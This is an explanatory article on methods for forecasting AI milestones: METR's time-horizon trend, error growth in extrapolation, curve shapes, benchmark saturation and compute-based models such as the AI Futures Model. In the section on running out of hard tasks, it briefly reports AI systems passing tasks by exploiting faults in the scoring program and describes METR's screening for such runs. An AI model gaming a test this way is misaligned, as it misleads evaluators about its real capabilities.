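The crossing-date formula helps to separate two objections to METR's trend: that AI does worse on real work than on tidy test tasks, and that it also improves more slowly there. If real-world horizons are ten times shorter but double at the same rate, a forecaster only has to add 3.3 doublings, or about fourteen months at 131 days each. If they double half as fast, the remaining wait is twice as long.

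Kwa and colleagues found evidence for the first objection and little for the second. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or the lack of any way to check an answer. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and they thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

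Ramez Naam thinks the rates differ as well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. At 80% success, the horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but the tasks are closer than METR's to the work that many forecasts are about.

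The slope can also be wrong because the estimates of how long tasks take people are inaccurate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The bugs came with estimates of how long an engineer who had studied the code would need to fix them. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four bugs that were estimated to take under 15 minutes. Underestimating the time easy tasks take makes the older models, which could do little else, look weaker than they were, so the later improvement looks steeper.

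### How the error grows with distance

Forecasts of older technologies give some idea of how quickly straight-line extrapolations become inaccurate. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), treat progress as a random walk with drift. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the trend continues from a higher cost than expected.

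In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K. A forecaster who estimates the drift from *m* years of changes and looks *τ* years ahead will have a squared error that averages

K² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. Future shocks are the larger source of error until τ exceeds *m*, when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back. Beyond that point, the slope error matters more.

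The example below applies the formula to a time horizon that doubles every 131 days, with three years of data and a made-up K of half a doubling per year. "Typical" means one standard deviation.

| Years ahead | Typical error, in doublings | Horizon wrong by a factor of | Date wrong by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4 months |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 7 months |
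| 8 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 12 months |

If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, the typical error after eight years would be 1.4 doublings, about half as much.

Farmer and Lafond checked their model on 53 technologies with backtests, which apply a method to data up to a past date and compare its forecasts with what followed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses the same procedure. The tester usually takes five yearly changes, forecasts each later value from them and records the errors, then repeats this for every other stretch of data that is long enough. Because these stretches overlap, one technology's errors aren't independent, so the tester also generates artificial histories from the model and checks whether they produce similar errors. In Farmer and Lafond's backtests, a version of the model that allowed shocks in successive years to be correlated worked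 well. Once they had scaled the errors for how far ahead each forecast was and how erratic each technology was, the errors followed roughly the same distribution.

*Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes another comparison of forecasting formulas, which found that Wright's law did slightly better than a steady trend over time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. But such tests can make the law look more accurate than it would be in practice. The 2017 paper assumes that the forecaster already knows future production, which someone who needs a date would have to forecast too.

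AI forecasters can use Farmer and Lafond's formula, but they have less reason to be confident in its results. The model assumes that the drift stays the same, and METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days suggest that it may have changed. If it has, the errors in the table are too small.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, or S-shaped

Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant. Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, which makes growth faster than exponential. Others expect an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off.

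Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because, with only two parameters, it explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of 12 leading models' horizons. A straight line through the horizons themselves fitted badly, and so did a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. More flexible curves would have fitted at least as well, but with only 12 points they would have partly fitted noise.

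A good fit so far doesn't rule out the other shapes, because they look alike early on. On a standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. Suppose horizons started out doubling every 131 days but can never exceed 120 hours. When the best model reaches 12 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 10%, and the doubling time is about 146 days. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so both rates are consistent with its data. But the horizon would reach a work month in June 2027 if it kept doubling every 131 days, and would never reach it under the 120-hour ceiling.

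Estimating the ceiling from early data is unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in the measurements can produce very different estimates.

A curve that speeds up is just as hard to detect. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from Opus 4.6, the one-month horizon would arrive in April 2027 instead of June, a two-month difference that noise could easily hide. The difference is much larger in the long run, because the times for all future doublings add up to 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029.

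An AI would have an infinite time horizon if it could complete any task an expert human can, however long, at least half the time. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-term trend must turn out to be faster than exponential. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that growth is already faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential for another decade and exceed that rate only in the last year before such a system is built.

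Forecasters therefore also consider what causes the trend. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to speed up its own development once horizons reached tens of hours, and the latest reports put GPT-6 Astra at about that level. They thought limits on computing power would slow growth somewhat. They were less sure how training models to carry out long series of actions would affect growth. Such training may explain the faster growth since 2024, and more of it could keep the pace high, or developers may already have made the easy gains.

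Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, accept that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but find that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of human time therefore aren't equal steps in difficulty, and a bend in the curve may partly reflect which tasks the models had reached.

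### The curve behind AI 2027

The choice of curve shape had a large effect on the time-horizon half of the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need and simulated how long AI would take to reach it. They gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. They also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, as in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin, who thinks METR's tasks are too artificial to support such forecasts, quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

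In June 2025, the pseudonymous critic titotal published a long critique of the model, objecting in part that its accelerating curve made the current horizon almost irrelevant. The invented curve above has the same property. Starting from 12 hours, it reaches a threshold of 20,000 hours, about ten years of work, in 886 days. Starting from 43 seconds, a thousandth as long, it takes 1,162 days, only nine months more. With a steady doubling time of 131 days, the lower start would delay the date by 3.6 years. A forecast based on the accelerating curve therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter, and very little on what AI can do today.

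titotal also objected that the curve fitted the past badly. Run backwards from Opus 4.6, the invented curve puts a two-second horizon in 2013, but GPT-2 reached two seconds in 2019. If the next doubling takes 89 days instead of 131, the curve misses by less than two years. So history counts strongly against some accelerating curves and only weakly against others.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially if AI is to match people at tasks of any length, and that a forecaster may give weight to this even if past data don't show it. This argument is a fair reason to include such a curve among the possibilities, but it doesn't support any particular rate of acceleration, and the forecast date depends heavily on that rate.

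### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many tests can provide more data on the shape of the trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single score from its results on many benchmarks. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. The calculation estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, rating a test as harder if only strong models pass it and a model as more able if it passes hard tests. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared even if they share no test, provided that other models' results connect the tests they took.

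The index has no maximum score, so a forecaster can extend it as a straight line without taking a logarithm. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, combining so many tests makes the score harder to interpret. METR's horizon is measured in hours of human work, while a score on the index has no obvious meaning outside it. To date a milestone, a forecaster must first decide what score it requires, perhaps by comparing the scores and horizons of models that have both. If a fixed number of points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, steady growth on the index means that horizons grow exponentially, and faster growth means a shorter doubling time.

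Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied the company's research for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). A score two years away at the old rate would be about thirteen months away at the new one (nine to sixteen months across the interval).

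That result depends on which models are in the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, followed by growth at the old rate. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. The two readings give very different long-range forecasts, because a jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings distant dates forward by more than near ones. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a single change of rate gives two straight lines with different slopes, whereas a curve like the one behind *AI 2027* requires the rate to keep rising.

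## When the test behind a trend changes or reaches its limit

Anyone who extends a trend to forecast a date assumes that later AI systems will take the same test as earlier ones, under the same conditions, and that the test will stay hard enough to tell them apart. If one of these assumptions fails, the trend line can bend even if AI is still progressing at the same rate.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, but found that the records couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. Costa audited the records instead, covering 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Forecasters want to isolate the model's contribution to a score, but according to Costa, the score also depends on the test version, the instructions and tools the model gets, the computing budget for each attempt, the marking method and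 the date.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when systems score so close to its maximum that it no longer measures progress. The real maximum is often below 100%, because tests contain mistakes. In the earlier example, bookkeeping software that got 95% of entries right in 2026 was on course for 99% in early 2029. But if the answer key is wrong for one entry in fifty, flawless software would score 98%, so the software would never reach the forecast 99%.

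Repairing the answer key raises scores, so a forecaster who compares scores from before and after the repair will see progress that didn't happen. A system that truly gets 80% of entries right would move from 78.4% to 80%, and its odds of a correct entry would rise by a tenth. For a system that truly gets 97% right, the odds would rise by two thirds.

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but METR can run out of tasks that AI systems fail. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total. The longest take about 30 hours. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged set "nearly saturated". METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

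METR estimates a system's ability from which tasks it can and can't do. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its horizon. For a rough calculation, suppose all 31 long tasks took people exactly 16 hours, and success fell with length as in the invented curve in the previous section. A system with a 16-hour horizon would solve 15 or 16 of them on average, one with a 32-hour horizon 20, and one with a 64-hour horizon 24. Each doubling of the horizon adds only four or five solved tasks, while luck in which tasks METR included typically moves the count by about three.

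More attempts at the same tasks don't help much, because a system tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR therefore needs more long tasks.

With so few informative tasks, decisions about which runs count as cheating can also change the result. AI systems sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before it settles the scores. In the rough calculation, changing four or five passes to failures would reduce a 32-hour horizon to 16 hours.

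Choices in the statistical analysis also matter more near the limit. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 was in its regularisation, a penalty that analysts add when fitting a curve to keep its parameters from becoming extreme. Such a penalty can make the curve too flat, so that it falls to 50% success at too long a task length.

A 20% cut in the latest horizons is only a third of a doubling, but it lowers the starting point and, because older horizons fell by less, also flattens the slope. Suppose a forecaster started from a 15-hour horizon and a doubling time of 131 days, measured over two years. If the correction cuts the latest horizon to 12 hours and leaves the one from two years earlier unchanged, the doubling time becomes 139 days. The correction alone then moves the predicted date for a horizon of one work month (167 hours) about ten weeks later.

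### Linking an old test to a new one

METR's January revision added tasks and moved the tests to different software. It also removed or changed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly marked. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. To see how the revision had changed the scale, Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven systems with results on both sets of tasks.

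A slope of one would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which would move the whole trend line up or down without changing the doubling time. Costa found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that slope, two systems whose old horizons differ by a factor of 2 have new horizons that differ by a factor of 2.3, so the same systems show a steeper trend on the new set.

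The next table applies this to the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured on the old tasks. The wait is the time a horizon takes to grow from one hour to one work month.

| Slope between old and new horizons | Doubling time on the new tasks | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change of scale) | 207 days | 4.2 years |
| 1.021 (low end of the interval) | 203 days | 4.1 years |
| 1.206 (estimate) | 172 days | 3.5 years |
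| 1.390 (high end of the interval) | 149 days | 3.0 years |

A forecaster who plots old results up to 2025 and new ones afterwards would see growth speed up by about a fifth where the two sets meet. Anyone looking for signs that AI has begun to accelerate its own development could easily mistake this change in growth for one.

But seven systems is a small sample. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. A sample this small would reliably detect only a slope that differs from one by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with results on both sets, if those results were as noisy and as closely bunched as these. METR's long-run doubling time also changed less than the slope suggests, from 207 days in the original study to 196 in January. Those two fits cover different models, but the comparison is a reason not to apply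 Costa's slope to the whole history since 2019.

The answer can also depend on how the forecaster transforms the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.976 using the logarithm of the odds and 1.312 using plain percentages. A forecaster using log-odds could therefore conclude that the new exam shifted every system's score by about the same amount, while one using percentages could conclude that it widened the differences between systems by about 31%. Six systems are too few to make either conclusion secure, and MMLU-Pro also tests somewhat different skills.

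Linking tests through more steps is riskier. Naam estimates that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes at that rate in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's figure is about 16 minutes after Naam's adjustments, which implies a benchmark horizon of about nine hours. That horizon comes from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling, and not from a METR measurement. The benchmark and workplace times also refer to different people, since METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. This could explain much of the gap, although by Naam's estimates a factor of three or four would remain.

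### METR's longer tasks

METR enlarged its test again in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones and that some are more open-ended. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

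These tasks raise the ceiling and cover some of the judgement that real research requires. They also make the human times less certain, because METR estimated how long people would need. Nguyen and Fithian report that even in January's set, 29% of the tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a usable measured time, up from about 12% (21 of 170) in the original set.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

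A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 131 days per doubling, so the forecast date for a one-month horizon can be off by that much even if the slope is right. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error in the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the strongest AI systems, and true growth would be faster than its chart shows.

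### Equal multiples and equal steps

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it doesn't hold.

Their fuller model gives every AI system an ability and every task a difficulty. The chance of success depends on the gap between the two, as in

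log odds of success = ability − β × difficulty,

where β sets how much the gap matters. A smooth curve then relates a task's expected difficulty to the logarithm of the time people need. The curve can't fall, but it can be steep in some places and flat in others, whereas METR's method requires a straight line. Individual tasks may be harder or easier than their length suggests, and tasks from the same family, such as variations on one puzzle, may share such a difference. The model also gives less weight to repeated runs, since they usually have the same result.

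A computer estimates the difficulties from the results, redraws the curve through them, and uses the new curve to improve the estimates. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI ability rises by one point every four months, and that difficulty rises by one point per doubling of human time, except in the flat stretch, where it rises by only a quarter of a point. The horizon would go from 2 minutes to 30 in about four months, but the same 15-fold increase from 30 minutes to 7.5 hours would take about sixteen months. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first four months would expect the 7.5-hour horizon far too early, and someone watching the later stage might think progress had stalled.

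To check the model, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and used it to predict the results on the rest. It predicted better than METR's approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

The same analysis makes it less likely that the faster growth in METR's trend since 2024 comes from the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities and plotted them against METR's published horizons, the two nearly matched. METR's straight-line method seems to smooth over the flat stretch, so its chart may still be a good record of ability where it misstates human time.

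It doesn't help with dates far beyond the test, because nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks longer than 30 hours. A task that takes a month of work is about 2.5 doublings longer than that. If difficulty keeps rising as before and each doubling takes 131 days, AI would reach month-long tasks in 11 months. It would take less than three months if the curve is as flat there as in the invented stretch, and 21 months if it is twice as steep as before.

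Human time may also be the wrong scale in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian mention METR's attempt to measure horizons on questions about videos, where the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed.

### Different set-ups and shared sources

The same AI system can get very different scores on the same test, depending on how the testers run it. METR uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose the software that gives each model its tools, and limits the time and the amount of text the model can use. Costa cites research in which the computing budget changed systems' scores and ranking, and other work in which different AI judges gave the same answers different scores.

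Suppose bookkeeping software closes a firm's annual accounts correctly in 60% of attempts. If the testers allow three independent attempts per firm and require only one to succeed, the score rises to 94%. The odds of passing rise from 1.5 to almost 15, which looks like more than three years of progress if the odds normally double each year. The gain would be smaller in practice, since repeated attempts tend to fail on the same cases. But if one developer reports a single attempt and another reports the best of three, a trend fitted to both results will partly reflect the difference in rules.

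Agreement between results is also weak evidence when they come from the same source. Costa counted 71 quantitative results, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's January set of tasks. That overstates the concentration a little. The sample has METR horizons for 26 systems at both 50% and 80% success, so the 52 results appear to count each system twice. Counting each once would give 58%. If METR overestimates how long its tasks take people, all of its horizons are too long, and adding more models to the chart won't reveal the error.

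Forecasters who want to relate capability to training compute have even less public data. Of Costa's 62 systems, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. No 2026 system in the sample with private weights has a compute estimate, so any fitted relationship has to rely on older models.

None of the 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, has a horizon in Costa's data. METR's log lists several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so part of this gap probably comes from which systems Costa selected or from using only results on the newer tasks.

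### Repairs and what they cost

Costa's main remedy for revised tests is to run the same panel of AI systems on both the old and new versions. The panel covers several developers and a wide range of scores, which also reduces the number of systems needed. Open-weight models suit this well because testers can keep a copy and run it again years later.

METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to evaluate one system. At that pace, testing 31 systems one after another would take seven to fourteen months, during which the best time horizon might double two or three times. Testing several systems at once or reusing a set-up that already works for an older model would be quicker.

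Raising the test's limit properly takes even more labour. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, which adds up to 668 hours of skilled work for a task that takes a work month. Thirty such tasks would take one person ten years of working time, not counting attempts by people who give up. Using expert estimates of how long tasks take would require far less labour, but it would bring back the errors in human completion times.

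Nguyen and Fithian propose publishing two plots alongside the horizons, one of how difficulty rises with human time and one of each system's chance of success at several fixed task lengths. Both require little beyond the existing data. They would reveal another flat or steep stretch once longer tasks exist, but they can't show in advance where it will be. When human time predicts success poorly, testers could also report ability directly. Forecasters would then lose human time as an easily understood unit, and would need another way to decide how much ability a milestone requires.

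Costa also wants other organisations to repeat the measurements independently, and forecasters to state the test version, tools and computing budget behind each date. Independent testing means paying for much of METR's work again, but stating the version takes almost no effort, and it matters for any forecast resolved using METR's chart. If METR changes its tasks, a question about when it will first report a one-month horizon can resolve months earlier or later, unless the resolution criterion names the set of tasks or gives a rule for converting between sets.

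## Models that forecast from computing power and research effort

Some forecasters project how much computing power AI developers will have and how much research will improve the use of it, then work out when the total will be enough for the milestone. This lets them estimate how the date would change if AI companies bought fewer chips or if AI took over much of the research, which they couldn't do by extending a line through test results.

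### Requirement and supply

The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that reaches the milestone, projects the size of the largest training run in each future year, and finds the date at which the largest run is big enough. Suppose the bookkeeping milestone needs a run 200,000 times the size of today's largest, and the largest run grows fivefold each year. The wait is

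ln(200,000) / ln(5) = 7.6 years.

Researchers also find better training methods, so later developers need less computation to reach the same performance. Forecasters account for these gains in algorithmic efficiency by projecting effective compute, which is the computation used multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If the computation used in the largest run grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the wait for a 200,000-fold increase falls to ln(200,000) / ln(15) = 4.5 years.

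Nobody knows these numbers well, so the forecaster gives each one a range and, as in cross-impact analysis, uses thousands of random draws from these ranges to estimate a probability for each date. Here are four draws from an invented forecast.

| Requirement, relative to today's largest training run | Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth in efficiency | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 times | 5× | 3× | 2.8 years |
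| 200,000 times | 4× | 2× | 5.9 years |
| 20 million times | 5× | 3× | 6.2 years |
| 20 million times | 3× | 2× | 9.4 years |

The wait for a milestone depends on the logarithm of the effective compute required, so if effective compute grows fast, a forecaster can be very unsure of the requirement and still give a fairly narrow range of dates. At 15-fold growth a year, a requirement 100 times larger adds only 1.7 years to the wait. It would add 13 years if effective compute doubled every two years.

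### Comparisons with the brain

For decades, forecasters used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and extended hardware trends to predict when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes their forecasts. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers, and in 1999 he moved his forecast to 2040. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029, and he has kept that date since.

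Luke Muehlhauser reviewed such projections for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and gave them very little weight. Estimates of how much computation the brain performs differed by many orders of magnitude, and the dates he collected ran from about 2019 to 2087. By one method associated with Moravec, hardware equal to a brain already cost about $3 an hour, yet no AI could do most human jobs. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. He saw no good way to extrapolate progress in software, and thought others who allowed for it were guessing.

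The AI Futures Project views the method more favorably because it thinks these early forecasts have held up well compared with what most people at the time would have predicted. Moravec's forecast of 2010 was still clearly wrong, and it is too early to judge Kurzweil's forecast of 2029.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much it would take to run one. Cotra called the biological reference points for this estimate "anchors". Cotra also projected algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent increase in training computation, which partly addresses Muehlhauser's complaint about software. The report's median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

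A forecaster who uses more than one anchor has to weight them. Suppose one anchor implies that the milestone requires 2,000 times the computing power of today's largest training run, and another implies 20 million times. If the largest run grows 15-fold a year, the milestone is 2.8 years away under the first anchor and 6.2 years away under the second. A forecaster who gives the first anchor a 70% weight will have a median near the earlier date, and one who gives it 30% will have a median near the later date, even if they agree about everything else.

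Sarma and colleagues report that computing power and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than Cotra assumed, and that updates to the forecast, including Cotra's own in 2022, moved to earlier dates. They also object that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades. This can happen when training requires more computation than a few years of rapidly rising spending can buy, because developers must then wait for slower improvements to make up the difference. More fundamentally, nobody has shown that a system trained with as much computation as a brain would be as capable as one.

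Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu published in 2023, estimates the computation needed to reach a milestone from scaling laws instead of biological reference points. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors shrink as developers train it with more computation and data. A forecaster can extend these laws to the point where the errors are small enough for the milestone, but must still judge how small that is.

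### When AI speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes AI's contribution to its own development, which the calculations so far leave out. Davidson kept the brain-based estimate of the compute requirement and divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. He then estimated how much effective compute would have to grow between when AI can do 20% of those tasks and when it can do all of them. In the model, as AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, which lets AI take over still more tasks.

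The speed-up cannot save much time if it starts late, because most of the wait is already over. In the invented case, suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress once effective compute is within a factor of 100 of the requirement. Efficiency then grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, so the rest of the wait takes 1.2 years instead of 1.7, and the total falls from 4.5 years to 4.0.

Research can also get harder as it goes on. Forecasters usually represent this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies to AI:

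dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is research effort, λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that efficiency's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5, then once efficiency has grown a hundredfold, E^λ must be ten times as large to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

In that paper, *E* is only the computing power used for experiments, on the assumption that a lack of chips limits research more than a lack of people. A chip shortage would then limit training runs and also slow the research that would make them more efficient. In the equation, efficiency can grow steadily only at a rate proportional to the growth rate of *E*, so halving the growth rate of computing power eventually halves that of efficiency too. In the invented case, halving computing power's growth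 rate (from 5× to about 2.2× a year) would lengthen the wait from 4.5 years to 6.4 if efficiency still tripled every year. If efficiency growth also halved immediately, the wait would be 9 years.

With Davidson's settings, the model gave 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms bring the model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the economy to the feedback loop. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output funds more investment. Its median settings give AGI in 2034.

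Sarma and colleagues point out that Davidson's results depend largely on the rate and ceiling of automation, which are as uncertain as the brain estimates. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

### The AI Futures Model step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published their model in December 2025. They keep Davidson's feedback loop but base their estimate of the requirement on METR's time horizons instead of the brain. Their main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Under a later definition, a company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

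The calculation runs as follows.

1. The forecaster enters projections for the leading company's computing power and research staff. Both grow more slowly in later years.
2. The model converts METR's trend, which relates time horizons to dates, into one that relates them to effective compute. It extends this trend to the horizon that an automated coder would need, which gives the effective compute required.
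3. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve has to match an estimate of how much AI helps programmers today and reach 100% at the requirement.
4. The model combines human and AI coding with the computing power available for experiments. Extra coding helps less and less, because experiments also need chips.
5. It multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The product is research effort.
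6. Research effort raises software efficiency *S* according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort, which is Jones's equation again. Multiplying *S* by training computation gives the new effective compute, and the cycle returns to step 3 until effective compute reaches the requirement.

The requirement in step 2 is still a judgement. Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. The second is 1,200 times as long as the first, a difference of about ten doublings. At 5.5 months per doubling, that growth would take nearly five years.

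An even more influential setting controls whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, as on the accelerating curve behind *AI 2027*. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&amp;D automation in ~2032* (2026), this setting alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating trend with a steady one and changed nothing else, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034. With a steady trend and a doubling time of four months, it was 2030.

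The structure of a model can matter as much as its settings. With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating horizons, the *AI 2027* time-horizon model predicted the superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone, for January 2027. The new model predicted it for December 2031. The AI Futures Project gives the following rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
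|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone arrives | 2 years later |
| New estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year later |

Part of the two-year change came from β, which sets how quickly software progress gets harder. The developers had not noticed that their old model assumed it never does. They say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. By their own standards, the old forecast therefore contained errors that no amount of test data would have revealed.

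The same equation also describes progress after the automated coder. Suppose research taste is proportional to the *m*th power of effective compute, and the company gets no more chips. The growth rate of software efficiency is then proportional to S^(m−β), so progress speeds up if *m* is greater than β and slows down if *m* is smaller. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before, but progress speeds up in 38% of his simulations.

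Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 but widened the spread in both directions. The project says that only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Readers can substitute their own inputs on its website.

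### A version with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon study, built a version with eight in about 15 hours and left time horizons out of it. In METR's note, the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do follows

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half/E)^v),

where *E* is effective compute, E_half is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further gains turn into automation. Humans do all the remaining tasks and are always the bottleneck, so automating a share *f* multiplies their labour on those tasks by 1/(1 − *f*). At 50% automation that is a factor of 2, and at 99% it is 100.

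In Kwa's model, research speed depends on labour raised to a power α, which is between about 0.1 and 0.35 for most of his inputs. Automating 99% of research multiplies labour by 100, so if α is 0.2, research becomes 100^0.2, or about 2.5, times as fast. Growth in computing power contributes separately.

The value of *v* has a large effect on the date. The next table shows a simplified calculation from Kwa's inputs, starting with 37.5% automation in January 2026. In it, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The calculation leaves out the feedback, which would bring the dates forward, and the later slowdown in computing power, which would push them back.
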